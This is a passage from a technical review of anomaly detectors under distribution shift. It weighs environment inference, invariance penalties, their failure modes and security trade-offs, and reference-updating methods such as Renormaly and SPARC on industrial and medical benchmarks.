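Here $X_v$ are the stable features and $X_s$ is any one unstable feature. The extra information must add nothing about the label once the stable features are known, but it must be rich enough to expose each unstable feature in at least one grouping. Under some further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to select the right features from a list. This guarantee does not extend to a general neural encoder.

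The time of recording often qualifies, but a direct cause or effect of the label does not, nor does a grouping computed freely from the inputs and labels. In one experiment, models trained on satellite data from other continents had to identify land cover in Africa. Accuracy was 66% with location as the extra information, 62.5% with climate, and 58% with ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute climate's weaker result to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps to predict land cover directly.

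The amount of information matters too. On photographs of faces where smiling was correlated with gender, ZIN received other attributes, such as age, instead of gender labels. With one attribute, its accuracy in the worst test setting was 48%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven, it was 67%. A method given the gender labels reached 75%.

### What this means when every example is normal

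ZIN cannot be applied directly to an anomaly detector's training data. When every label is "normal", the label has no uncertainty, so every $H$ is zero. The first condition then always holds and the second never does.

Grouping normal data by similarity and applying PCIR to the groups would avoid the need for varied labels, but the groups could be wrong. Suppose healthy slides come in two tissue types, coded 0 and 1, and two stains, coded 0 and 2, with all four combinations equally common. The standard clustering algorithm k-means, asked for two groups, would separate the stains because they are farther apart, and PCIR would then remove the stain, as intended. If the stains were coded 0 and 0.5, k-means would separate the tissue types instead, and PCIR would train the encoder to discard tissue type, which it should keep.

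*Improving Anomalous Sound Detection through Pseudo-anomalous Set Selection and Pseudo-label Utilization* (2025) uses k-means clusters in place of missing labels on machine recordings. The paper warns that training on these clusters can make a model focus on background noise, and adds a loss to counteract this. The clusters do not replace environment labels, however, because each recording is already identified as coming from the original or the new conditions.

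Outside anomaly detection, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, cluster industrial records by features that describe operating conditions and merge groups that are too small. They then train a model whose prediction error varies little between groups, which requires class labels. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) is closer to what a detector needs because it can infer environments by clustering representations learned without class labels, though it still uses them to fit a classifier afterwards.

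No one appears to have published a method that discovers environments from normal data alone and trains an anomaly detector to be invariant across them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that recovering the stable features can be impossible when environments are too similar, even if they are known, so better clustering would not remove every obstacle. For example, dividing one camera's pictures into ten groups does not show how a second camera would change them.

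Time stamps are a more promising source of groups because many systems record them anyway. Xu and colleagues use them in WhENDS, a detector for networks whose connections change over time. At each time step $t$, it estimates the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ of the representations of normal connections, then rescales every representation $z$ to

$$\tilde z = \Sigma_t^{-1/2}(z - \mu_t).$$

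If normal values have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in one month and mean 9 and standard deviation 4 in the next, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both a 9 in the first month and a 17 in the second into 2. During use, anomalies distort the measured mean and covariance, so WhENDS adds 1% to 10% random connections to its training data and learns to predict the distortion. It also learns how the normal statistics change over time. WhENDS outperformed nine other detectors on four datasets, but the test anomalies were artificial too, which may have made the distortion easier to predict.

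A method can also avoid inferring environments by assuming what a shift looks like. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) assumes that a new lamp affects most of an image while a defect affects a small part. It subtracts the features of the most similar stored normal patch from each patch's own features. It then splits the differences into a component shared by many patches and one confined to a few, and scores only the second. On the aero-engine blades of AeBAD-S, this raised AUROC from 0.678 to 0.729 without any labels or images from the new conditions.

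The assumption was wrong for large defects, which also affect many patches. AUROC for one of the four types of blade damage fell from 0.889 to 0.780. On four MVTec categories without shift, average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.913, a much larger loss than GNL's on unchanged MVTec images.

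## When can matching normal data across environments hide anomalies?

PCIR treats every difference between two hospitals' healthy slides as a nuisance to remove. But detecting anomalies may require some of those differences, for example because the hospitals see different patients, or because a tumour alters the same feature as a new stain. In those cases, training makes the detector less sensitive to certain anomalies, and this loss can't be detected from healthy slides alone.

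### Hospitals with different mixes of healthy tissue

Suppose healthy tissue comes in two types, A and B. At the first hospital 90% of healthy slides are type A and 10% are type B, and at the second the proportions are the other way round. If the encoder ignores style, type A has the same distribution of representations, $P_A$, at both hospitals, and so does type B, with $P_B$. An exact match between the hospitals then requires

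$$0.9\,P_A + 0.1\,P_B = 0.1\,P_A + 0.9\,P_B,$$

which simplifies to $P_A = P_B$. The encoder has to represent the two types alike. The same result follows from any difference in the mix, even 51% against 49%.

Now suppose cell density is 0 for type A and 1 for type B, and a tumour has density 3 but otherwise looks healthy. The encoder multiplies density by a weight $v$, and the detector scores a slide by its distance from the nearer healthy type, so the tumour scores $2v$. The table uses a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$.

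| $v$ | Squared MMD, 90/10 against 10/90 | Squared MMD, 60/40 against 40/60 | Tumour's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is zero only when $v = 0$, which makes the tumour look healthy. In practice the penalty is soft, and it grows with the square of the difference in mix, so the pressure to discard density is 16 times weaker in the 60/40 case. A nonlinear encoder could also merge the healthy types without losing the tumour. For example, density × (density − 1) is 0 for both healthy types and 6 for the tumour. But the penalty is also zero for an encoder that discards density, so it does not favour either one.

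An encoder that uses style can also match the hospitals by swapping the codes for A and B at one hospital, just as the earlier encoder reversed its codes for healthy tissue and tumours.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for classifiers. In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled examples in a source environment and unlabelled examples in a target environment. In the example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2, so one simple rule classifies every input in both environments correctly. An encoder that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs makes the two distributions identical. But every encoded point then has opposite labels in the two environments, so any classifier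 that uses the encoded inputs has error rates $\varepsilon_S$ in the source and $\varepsilon_T$ in the target that add up to 1.

They also prove a general lower bound. If the labels $Y$ differ in distribution between environments by more than the representations $Z$ do, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2,$$

where $d_{JS}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Applied to the two hospitals, with tissue type as the label and matched representations, the bound is 0.27. Direct counting gives a stronger result. A classifier that receives matched representations must call the same share of slides type B at both hospitals, while the true shares are 10% and 90%, so its error rates sum to at least 0.8. If the encoder also ignores style, they sum to exactly 1, which is no better than guessing.

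PCIR compares only healthy slides, so it avoids the best-known form of this problem, which arises when tumour rates differ. The problem remains when the mix of healthy tissue differs. Conditioning on tissue type as well fixes this, because type A is then compared only with type A and type B only with type B. In the example, the penalty is then zero at $v = 1$, and the encoder can keep density. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this approach for classifiers, after calling plain matching "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. However, the approach requires labels for the healthy types, and each type must occur at both hospitals.

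Rescaling anomaly scores after encoding can correct a threshold that suits one type of normal data better than another, but it cannot recover density information that the encoder has discarded. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) describes how class labels make it easy to rescale scores separately for each normal class. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) rescales the scores of machine recordings by local density, since different kinds of normal sound form tighter or looser clusters.

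A loss that preserves distances may help when there are no type labels. Michau and Fink (2020), in *Unsupervised Transfer Learning for Anomaly Detection*, faced an extreme difference in mix. They had healthy data from one simulated jet engine in five operating modes, such as take-off and landing, but from a second engine only in high-altitude cruising. An exact match would merge all five modes. They trained an encoder adversarially to make the engines hard to tell apart, and added the loss

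$$\sum_{S} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} \Big|\, \|X_i - X_j\| - \eta_S \|F_i - F_j\| \,\Big|,$$

where $S$ is the data from one engine, $F_i$ is the encoded version of input $X_i$, and $\eta_S$ is a scaling factor. The loss compares examples only within an engine. It therefore discourages merging two modes of the same engine, but allows the encoder to remove differences between engines.

A detector trained only on the second engine's cruising data flagged almost every healthy example from that engine's other four modes. With equally small samples from both engines, a detector trained on the pooled data had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on faulty examples) of 85% to 93%, depending on the mode. A detector trained on the aligned data had 99% to 100%. Matching can therefore preserve the differences between normal types. However, Michau and Fink did not test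 alignment without the distance loss, so it is unclear how much that loss contributed. They also had to choose a distance between inputs, and they describe choosing one for images as an open problem.

The length of training also matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained adversarial classifiers on digits, accuracy in the target environment rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation*, saw the same pattern in IRAD, a detector that learns an invariant representation from normal data. IRAD performed best after about five passes through the data. They attribute the decline to a version of the lower bound in which the labels are "normal" and "anomalous". This explanation is doubtful because that bound is zero whenever anomalies are equally common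 in both environments.

IRAD's results are also evidence that matching can help despite these risks. With only ten normal images from the target environment, it had the highest AUROC in 17 of 20 tests on drawings and product photographs of everyday objects (18 according to the paper's text). For bicycles, it scored 85.7% on drawings, compared with 57.7% for the best alternative.

A penalty that falls to zero can even be a bad sign. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* shows this for a source machine with normal and faulty data and a target machine with only normal data. If the two machines' normal data match and the faults remain separate, the squared MMD is

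$$\pi^2\, \|\mu_{\text{fault}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}\|^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of faulty data at the source and each $\mu$ is a distribution's mean in the kernel's feature space. Driving the penalty lower would pull the faults towards the normal data. In the hospital example, likewise, an encoder that keeps density has a penalty of 0.50. On the one pair of bearings in the experiment, adding only an MMD penalty hardly changed F1, which was 0.67 with it and 0.66 without it. Flagging everything would have scored about 0.80.

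### Anomalies that resemble the shift

A new laboratory's stain may make slides darker, and some tumours may also show up mainly as darker tissue. An encoder that ignores darkness will then miss those tumours even if every hospital has the same mix of healthy tissue.

An anomaly's effect can partly overlap with the shift between environments. Suppose an anomaly moves an input's representation by a distance $a$, at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of the shift. If training removes the direction of the shift, the remaining distance is $a \sin\theta$. An anomaly at right angles to the shift keeps its full distance, one at 30° keeps half, and one at 10° keeps only 17%. Matching is therefore safest when anomalies change several features, at least one of which does not vary with the environment.

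In the bearing experiments, the researchers created a shift of this kind by adding regular vibrations to the target machine's signal, like those from shafts and gears, which can mask or mimic a fault. At the weakest level of added vibration, a classifier trained with the MMD penalty flagged every faulty stretch of signal, but only 27% of its alarms were genuine. The full method, which also uses adversarial training and penalises alarms on known normal data from the target machine, raised that share to 48% and still caught 99% of the faults. At the strongest level, it raised the share from 27% to 40% but caught only 92% of the faults. Normal examples from the new conditions can therefore help to distinguish a shift from a fault. However, the classifier had also learned from labelled faults on the source machine, and an anomaly detector has no such labels.

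Anomaly status may also influence style directly, through the arrow $W \to X_e$ in the causal graph. Carvalho and colleagues exclude this case from their conjecture that matching normal data is enough. Suppose 80% of tumour slides and 20% of healthy slides stain dark at the first hospital. Ranking slides by darkness alone would give an AUROC of 0.80 there. If 20% of healthy slides at the second hospital also stain dark, the matching penalty does not push the encoder to discard darkness. If 60% of healthy slides and 90% of tumour slides stain dark there, the penalty does push the encoder to discard it, even though darkness alone would still give an AUROC of 0.65 within that hospital.

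Discarding stain darkness may still be the right choice. A third hospital might stain everything dark, which would make darkness useless, or stain healthy tissue darker than tumours, which would make it misleading. Invariance protects against such changes but reduces accuracy somewhat under familiar conditions, so it is not worthwhile if the link between staining and disease holds wherever the detector will be used.

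### Too few environments, or the wrong ones

Matching can also fail because the training hospitals do not vary enough. Take a linear encoder with weights $b$ on $d$ style features, and suppose that $K$ hospitals differ only in their average style, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$. Matching requires

$$b^\top(\mu_i - \mu_j) = 0 \quad \text{for every pair of hospitals.}$$

These are at most $K - 1$ independent conditions, so at least $d + 1 - K$ directions of style remain unconstrained. With two hospitals ($K = 2$) and 20 style features ($d = 20$), that leaves at least 19 unconstrained directions. A new hospital that differs in one of them can still set off false alarms.

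In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) find the same threshold for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with labelled data. In their linear model, having more environments than style features is enough to exclude style, under mild conditions. Otherwise, a shortcut of the kind Ming and colleagues described can satisfy the invariance condition while using $d + 1 - K$ directions of style. A classifier that relies on this shortcut makes fewer training errors than the best classifier that ignores style, so training will favour the shortcut.

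Their nonlinear result is more troubling. They construct an encoder that keeps only the relevant features when an input's style is close to that of a training environment, and keeps all features otherwise. With 100 style features, one version of this encoder differs from the ideal encoder on fewer than four training examples in a million. The 100,810 healthy patches from two hospitals in the Camelyon17 experiment would probably contain no such example. However, in an environment far from all the training ones, the resulting classifier behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained one. If the link between style and label is also strong enough and is reversed in that environment, the classifier is wrong more than 95% of the time.

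These theorems apply to classifiers with two labels, not to PCIR. However, an encoder for normal data could switch behaviour in the same way and hide anomalies, as the product encoder did in its new environment.

The theorems prove that bad encoders exist, but not that training finds them. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, although their theory requires many more. PCIR also improved detection in unseen hospitals after training on two hospitals. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) gives a more optimistic theoretical result. It shows that any class of rules that a computer can learn from a finite sample in one environment can also be learned across a family of environments, provided that the training environments are a random sample from that family. However, five hospitals that agreed to share data are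 unlikely to be a random sample, and a hospital with a new type of scanner may lie outside the family.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to produce altered versions of the training data and makes invariance to those alterations a hard constraint. This adds styles missing from the original environments, but only those that the generative models can produce.

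### How invariance methods compare with ordinary training

There is much more evidence from classifiers than from anomaly detectors, and it is mostly discouraging. *WILDS* compared ordinary training with IRM, CORAL and the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues. Overall, the three alternatives did no better than ordinary training and were sometimes much worse. They helped on one dataset, CivilComments, but still performed worse under shift than under familiar conditions.

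*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, which PCIR does not do.

Later results on the same benchmark show how small or uneven the gains are. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ordinary training averaged 63.3% accuracy over five image datasets and IRM averaged 61.6%. IRM was 1 to 1.5 points better on two datasets but 7 points worse on another. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) tests an MMD penalty between environments on coloured digits. When the test images reversed the usual link between colour and label, accuracy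 was 22.5% with the penalty and 21.1% with ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so the images contained usable information that training with the penalty did not capture.

Part of the problem with IRM is the method itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems with unlimited data, and that it is extremely sensitive to sampling.

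Recent papers have not overturned this conclusion. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still calls ordinary training "hard to beat", and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the DomainBed result. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) cites Rosenfeld and colleagues' failure cases as a challenge to the assumption that invariant features generalise. Ordinary training does not guarantee robustness either. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, a method that kept a general pretrained network's features fixed did better than ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset.

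These comparisons make PCIR's gains less likely to hold up under a stricter test, especially since its unmodified detectors were not tuned comparably. But the comparisons are not conclusive, because invariance has more to add for detectors, which have no labelled anomalies to show that a background is unreliable.

### Can an attacker exploit the ignored features?

Carvalho and colleagues argue that invariance also improves security, because an adversary cannot expect to evade detection by changing an anomaly's environment or style. They are partly right, since a fraudster gains nothing by moving a payment to business hours if the detector ignores the hour.

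The argument depends on choosing the style features correctly. For the customer who never shops at night, the hour of a purchase may be the only sign of theft. More generally, an attacker wants an anomalous input $x'$ whose representation $f(x')$ equals the representation $f(x)$ of some normal input $x$. If a linear encoder reduces $d$ features to $r$ independent ones, there are $d - r$ independent ways to change an input without changing its representation. Each direction that training removes adds another, which helps the attacker only if it allows a harmful change.

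Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that classifiers do ignore changes that matter. They could alter the class-specific content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing the network's internal activations. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that a common defence, training classifiers to ignore all sufficiently small changes to an image, can make this worse. Classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to small changes that altered an image's true label.

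These attacks may not carry over directly to anomaly detectors. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the weakness partly to the standard classification loss, which a network can minimise without keeping everything that defines a class. Training a detector with a reconstruction loss tends to preserve more of these details, but adding an invariance penalty can remove some of them, so the balance between the two losses affects security as well as accuracy.

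A bank could reduce the risk by monitoring the hour separately, with a different threshold for each customer. This would catch a theft at 3 a.m., but it would bring back some false alarms when an honest customer starts working nights.

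## Is the representation at fault, or the normal reference it is compared with?

PCIR and most competing methods change the encoder so that normal inputs from a new setting resemble the stored ones. A detector can instead keep the encoder and change the normal reference. In the earlier example with four numbers per slide, a healthy slide from the new hospital, (1, 0, 0, 3), scored 0.9 because the reference was a healthy slide from the old hospital. If the reference is a healthy slide from the new hospital, (1, 0, 0, 3) scores 0 and the tumour, (0, 1, 0, 3), scores 0.1, the same as at the old hospital. The encoder still records the stain, but the stain no longer raises the healthy slide's score because the reference has the same stain.

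In *Renormaly*, Cao and colleagues argue that an outdated reference causes most of the damage when imaging conditions change.

### Dividing up the lost AUROC

A drop in AUROC does not reveal its own cause. The encoder's features may no longer separate defects from normal parts, or they may still do so while the reference is out of date. Cao and colleagues distinguish the two with five quantities:

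- $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the detector's AUROC in the original and the new set-up, both with the original reference.
- $A_t^{\text{ref}}$ is its AUROC in the new set-up after an update to the reference alone.
- $A_s^*$ and $A_t^*$ are the highest AUROC that any score computed from the same features could reach in each set-up.

The loss then splits into three parts:

$$A_s - A_t = \underbrace{(A_s^* - A_t^*)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{(A_t^{\text{ref}} - A_t)}_{\text{recovered by the update}} + \underbrace{\big[(A_t^* - A_t^{\text{ref}}) - (A_s^* - A_s)\big]}_{\text{change in efficiency}}.$$

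This is an identity because everything on the right-hand side cancels except $A_s$ and $A_t$. The last part compares how far the detector falls below its ceiling in the two set-ups.

Suppose a detector scores 95 in the original set-up, 75 in the new one and 94 after the update, and the ceiling is 98 in the original set-up and 96 in the new one. The detector loses 20 points in the new set-up. Lost information accounts for 2 of them, and the update recovers 19. The change in efficiency is $(96-94)-(98-95) = -1$, because the updated detector is 2 points below its ceiling and the original was 3 points below.

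In practice nobody knows the ceilings. What researchers can measure is the recovered fraction,

$$\phi = \frac{A_t^{\text{ref}} - A_t}{A_s - A_t},$$

which is $19/20 = 0.95$ here. It limits how much information the shift can have destroyed. The updated detector cannot exceed its ceiling, so the ceiling has fallen by no more than the original detector's shortfall plus the part of the loss that the update did not recover:

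$$\text{lost information} \;\le\; (A_s^* - A_s) + (1-\phi)(A_s - A_t).$$

No AUROC exceeds 100, so the first term is at most 5 in the example. The second is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, so the shift has destroyed at most 6 points' worth of information.

The bound is useful only for detectors that were accurate to begin with. If a detector falls from 75 to 60 and the update brings it back to 75, $\phi$ is a perfect 1, but the features could still have lost information worth up to 25 points that the detector never used.

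### Which shifts destroy information?

Cao and colleagues model a shift as a change to the features that depends on random influences unrelated to the image or its defects. Such a shift cannot raise the best detection performance the features allow, because anyone with the original features could simulate the shift and get the same results. If the shift changes every image's features by the same reversible rule, the best possible performance does not change.

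For a more exact condition, suppose the features of normal images follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, a defect moves them by $a$, and the shift adds Gaussian noise with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. The ceiling is unchanged exactly when

$$\Sigma_n \Sigma^{-1} a = 0,$$

whatever $m$ is. In other words, a constant offset is harmless, and so is random variation, provided that none of it lies along the direction that best separates defects from normal parts.

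The factory with scores of $N(0,1)$ for good parts and $N(3,1)$ for defective ones is a one-dimensional case. A new camera that adds 2 to every score leaves the ceiling at 0.98. A flickering lamp that adds random amounts with variance 3 doubles the standard deviation, which lowers the ceiling to $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.86$, and a new reference cannot raise it.

If the flicker affects only a second feature, unrelated to defects, the representation keeps the information needed to detect them. But a detector that measures distance over both features will still do worse, and recentring its reference will not help much. The detector has to ignore the second feature, which is what invariance training tries to achieve. So a new reference may not be enough even when the ceiling is high.

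The model also rules out shifts that add information, although the new lighting that helped PatchCore on RobustAD's metal parts may have been one.

### The test with 16 normal images

To measure $\phi$, Cao and colleagues built nearest-neighbour detectors on four frozen encoders and tested them on RobustAD, which shows products under 16 changed set-ups. When a detector lost at least 5 points on a new set-up, they rebuilt its reference from 16 normal images of that set-up. For comparison, they added 16 images to the original reference, so that the amount of data alone could not explain the gain from rebuilding.

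| Encoder | Mean AUROC points lost | Median $\phi$ | Set-ups with $\phi \ge 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 9 of 9 |
| DINOv2 | 39.8 | 0.93 | 9 of 9 |
| CLIP | 45.2 | 0.99 | 11 of 11 |
| WideResNet-50 | 41.2 | 0.93 | 10 of 11 |

The evidence on RobustAD is strong because the losses were large, the four encoders differ greatly in age and training, and the update recovered at least half of the loss in 39 of 40 cases.

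On AeBAD-S, the set of aero-engine blades, four normal images from each set-up raised PatchCore's average only from 71.1 to 73.1, compared with a rise from 70.8 to 84.8 on RobustAD. The figures in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* suggest why. PatchCore scored 75.2 on blades photographed as in training, 74.1 with a new background, 74.6 with new illumination and 60.1 from a new viewpoint, so only the viewpoint did much harm. Even a perfect repair of every shift would have raised the average by only about 4 points, because most of the difficulty comes from the blades themselves. Since PatchCore scores only about 75 without any shift, we can infer almost nothing from the bound about how much its features lost.

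### How Renormaly corrects the comparison

Renormaly, from the same paper, starts with a teacher-student detector whose student receives partly masked images during training. At each position $p$ in an image, the residual $r(p)$ is the teacher's feature vector minus the student's. The reference $\mu(p)$ is the average residual at that position over the training images. Both networks stay fixed after training.

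The first correction needs no images from the new set-up. It uses altered copies of the training images, with seven changes to light and colour and five to the background. Comparing the teacher's features before and after each alteration gives a set of nuisance directions, 16 for each of the two groups. For a test image, the method measures how far $r(p) - \mu(p)$ extends along each direction $j$, and calls this $c_j(p)$. The energy along that direction is the squared median over all positions,

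$$e_j = \big(\text{median}_p\, |c_j(p)|\big)^2.$$

If $e_j$ exceeds its usual level in the training images, $\lambda_j$, the method multiplies every $c_j(p)$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_j / e_j}$.

In an image with five positions and a usual level of 1, a new lamp might produce a value of 4 at four positions and a scratch a value of 12 at the fifth. The median is 4 and the energy is 16, so the method divides every value by 4, which leaves the scratch at 3 and the other positions at 1. Without the new lamp, the values might be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 12. The median would then be 1, and the method would change nothing. However, the cap would weaken a defect that covers more than half of the image, because such a defect would look like a new lamp.

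The second correction uses $k$ normal images that someone has checked. The method computes their mean residual $m$ and moves new residuals by a share $w$ of the offset $m - \mu$, where

$$w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{estimated sampling noise in } m}{\text{squared length of } m - \mu}\right).$$

With one image, much of the offset may be due to chance features of that image. If the offset's squared length is 10 and the estimated noise is 4, $w$ is 0.6. With four images, the noise would be about 1, and $w$ would be 0.9 for the same offset. With two or more images, the method also discounts the directions in which the images differ, again by the share $w$.

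### Results on real changes of imaging conditions

The table gives average AUROC in per cent with 0, 1 and 4 normal images from each set-up. Cao and colleagues list GNL under the name of its code repository, ADShift. INP-Former is a 2025 detector that takes its normal reference from the test image itself.

| Method | Encoder | AeBAD-S: 0 | 1 | 4 | RobustAD: 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
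| PatchCore | WideResNet-50 | 71.1 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| GNL | WideResNet-50 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 71.3 | 81.9 | 85.8 |
| FiCo | WideResNet-50 | 60.1 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 68.9 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| INP-Former | DINOv2 | 73.6 | 78.6 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| Dinomaly | DINOv2 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| RAD | DINOv3 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 73.9 | 80.5 | 88.7 |
| Renormaly | DINOv3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 |

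GNL and FiCo, the two methods that learn invariance from altered copies, did little or no better than PatchCore on RobustAD when they had no images from the new set-up. Both improved greatly when given one such image. FiCo's 16-point gain on AeBAD-S from one image is so large that its initial training may have been poorly suited to the blades.

Only the gains of PatchCore and RAD can be attributed to the reference alone, because these two methods add the new images to their memory and change nothing else. The other four rivals fine-tune on the images, which also changes parts of the trained network. With four images, PatchCore and RAD gained 14 to 15 points on RobustAD and at most 2 on AeBAD-S.

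The encoders differ as well, so Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with matching ones. This table uses no images from the new set-ups.

| Encoder | Test set | Best rival | Renormaly's detector, uncorrected | Renormaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | AeBAD-S | 74.7 (GNL) | 72.2 | 86.1 |
| | RobustAD | 71.3 (GNL) | 70.4 | 78.0 |
| DINOv2 | AeBAD-S | 79.5 (Dinomaly) | 78.3 | 90.6 |
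| | RobustAD | 74.6 (INP-Former) | 75.8 | 85.4 |
| DINOv3 | AeBAD-S | 74.5 (RAD) | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| | RobustAD | 73.9 (RAD) | 83.0 | 85.4 |

With the two older encoders, the uncorrected detector is about as good as its rivals, and the correction adds 8 to 14 points. With DINOv3, the correction adds only 2 to 4 points, and most of the lead over rivals comes from the uncorrected detector. The headline figures of 87.6 and 85.4 are therefore weaker evidence for the correction than they appear in the first table, and the WideResNet-50 results are better evidence.

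Renormaly's advantage on RobustAD disappears with one normal image from each set-up. With WideResNet-50, FiCo then scores 83.0, Renormaly 82.7 and GNL 81.9. FiCo and GNL are also better at marking where the defect is, scoring 85.7 and 84.9 against Renormaly's 77.3 on a measure of how well the marked area covers each defect.

The uncorrected WideResNet-50 detector may also be a weak control on AeBAD-S. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, which introduced the dataset, proposed a similar method called MMR. It uses the same teacher and trains a student to reconstruct the teacher's features from images with 40% of the patches masked. The idea is that the relation between the parts of a blade changes less than the blade's overall appearance. The paper reports an average of 84.7 for MMR and 81.0 for plain reverse distillation. Both scores are higher than those of every rival in the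 first table when no new images are available. The two papers use different test images and settings, so small differences between their scores mean little.

| Condition in AeBAD-S | PatchCore | Reverse distillation | MMR | Renormaly, no new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 75.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| New background | 74.1 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 92.3 |
| New illumination | 74.6 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
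| New viewpoint | 60.1 | 71.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |

Renormaly leads PatchCore by 10 points even on blades photographed under the same conditions as in training. Its lead under new illumination is hardly any larger, so little of that lead comes from robustness. Its lead under a new viewpoint is 27 points, but the altered copies do not include changes of viewpoint, and Cao and colleagues say that the first correction leaves such shifts unchanged. Renormaly's newer encoder is a more likely explanation.

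In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, ignoring style more strictly made detection worse. Removing the nuisance directions entirely, instead of capping the energy along them, lowered AUROC from 87.6 to 86.5 on AeBAD-S and from 85.4 to 83.6 on RobustAD. The uncorrected detector scored 83.0 on RobustAD, so complete removal lost three quarters of the benefit there, presumably because defects also show up along some of those directions. The choice of directions mattered less than one might expect. Using the directions in which features vary most, without any altered copies, gave 86.1 on AeBAD-S and 85.0 on RobustAD.

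Renormaly scores 99.2 on unshifted MVTec AD images, half a point below Dinomaly, so the correction seems to do little harm when there is no shift. Very small defects remain hard to detect, and the cap can weaken their signal further.

### Evidence from other detectors

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested a related correction on seven detectors, with up to eight checked normal images from the new batch of products. At each position in the image, their method finds the directions $V$ in which the new normal images differ from one another. It then replaces each feature vector $f$ with

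$$f - VV^\top (f - m),$$

where $m$ is the mean of the new images at that position. For detectors with a stored reference, it applies the same formula to the training features and rebuilds the reference from them.

Suppose each part has two features, brightness and crack size, and two good parts from the new batch are at (2, 0) and (4, 0). They differ only in brightness, so the method sets brightness to their mean, 3, for every part. A good part at (6, 0) and a training part at (0, 0) both move to (3, 0). A cracked part at (6, 5) moves to (3, 5) and is still easy to spot.

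With eight images, average AUROC rose by 13.8 points across AeBAD-S and MVTec AD 2, a newer industrial dataset with unfamiliar lighting at test time. On two datasets without a deliberate shift, the seven detectors' average changes ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The improvement depended on using images from the new batch, which produced a gain of 14.3 points, while normal images from the original training set produced a change of about $-0.3$.

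These results support the claim that a frozen encoder often retains the information needed for detection, but they fit less well with the idea that only the reference is wrong. Han and colleagues found that correcting the mean alone could do harm, and that the gain came from removing directions of variation from both training and test features. This amounts to a simple invariant representation, fitted after training from eight images. Like other invariant representations, it may discard information needed to find defects, because the eight images may differ in ways that matter for finding them.

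How much a few images help depends on how the detector uses them. The detectors again differed on AeBAD-S, where PatchCore gained 2.2 points and SubspaceAD, which models normal features by their main directions of variation, gained 14.5 to reach 88.1.

Gains also shrank when Han and colleagues kept every photograph of the calibration scenes out of the test. Part of the benefit in the main experiment may therefore come from testing on objects the detector has already seen. Renormaly also takes its normal images at random from the test set, which could inflate its results in the same way. Mistakes in checking the eight parts are less of a concern, at least for AUROC, because the average gain stayed positive with up to three defective parts among them.

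### Correcting each image from its own residuals

ShiftSplit-AD is the extreme case because it uses only the test image and the original store of normal features. It filters out differences shared by many patches. The method improved detection on AeBAD-S but worsened it on unshifted MVTec images.

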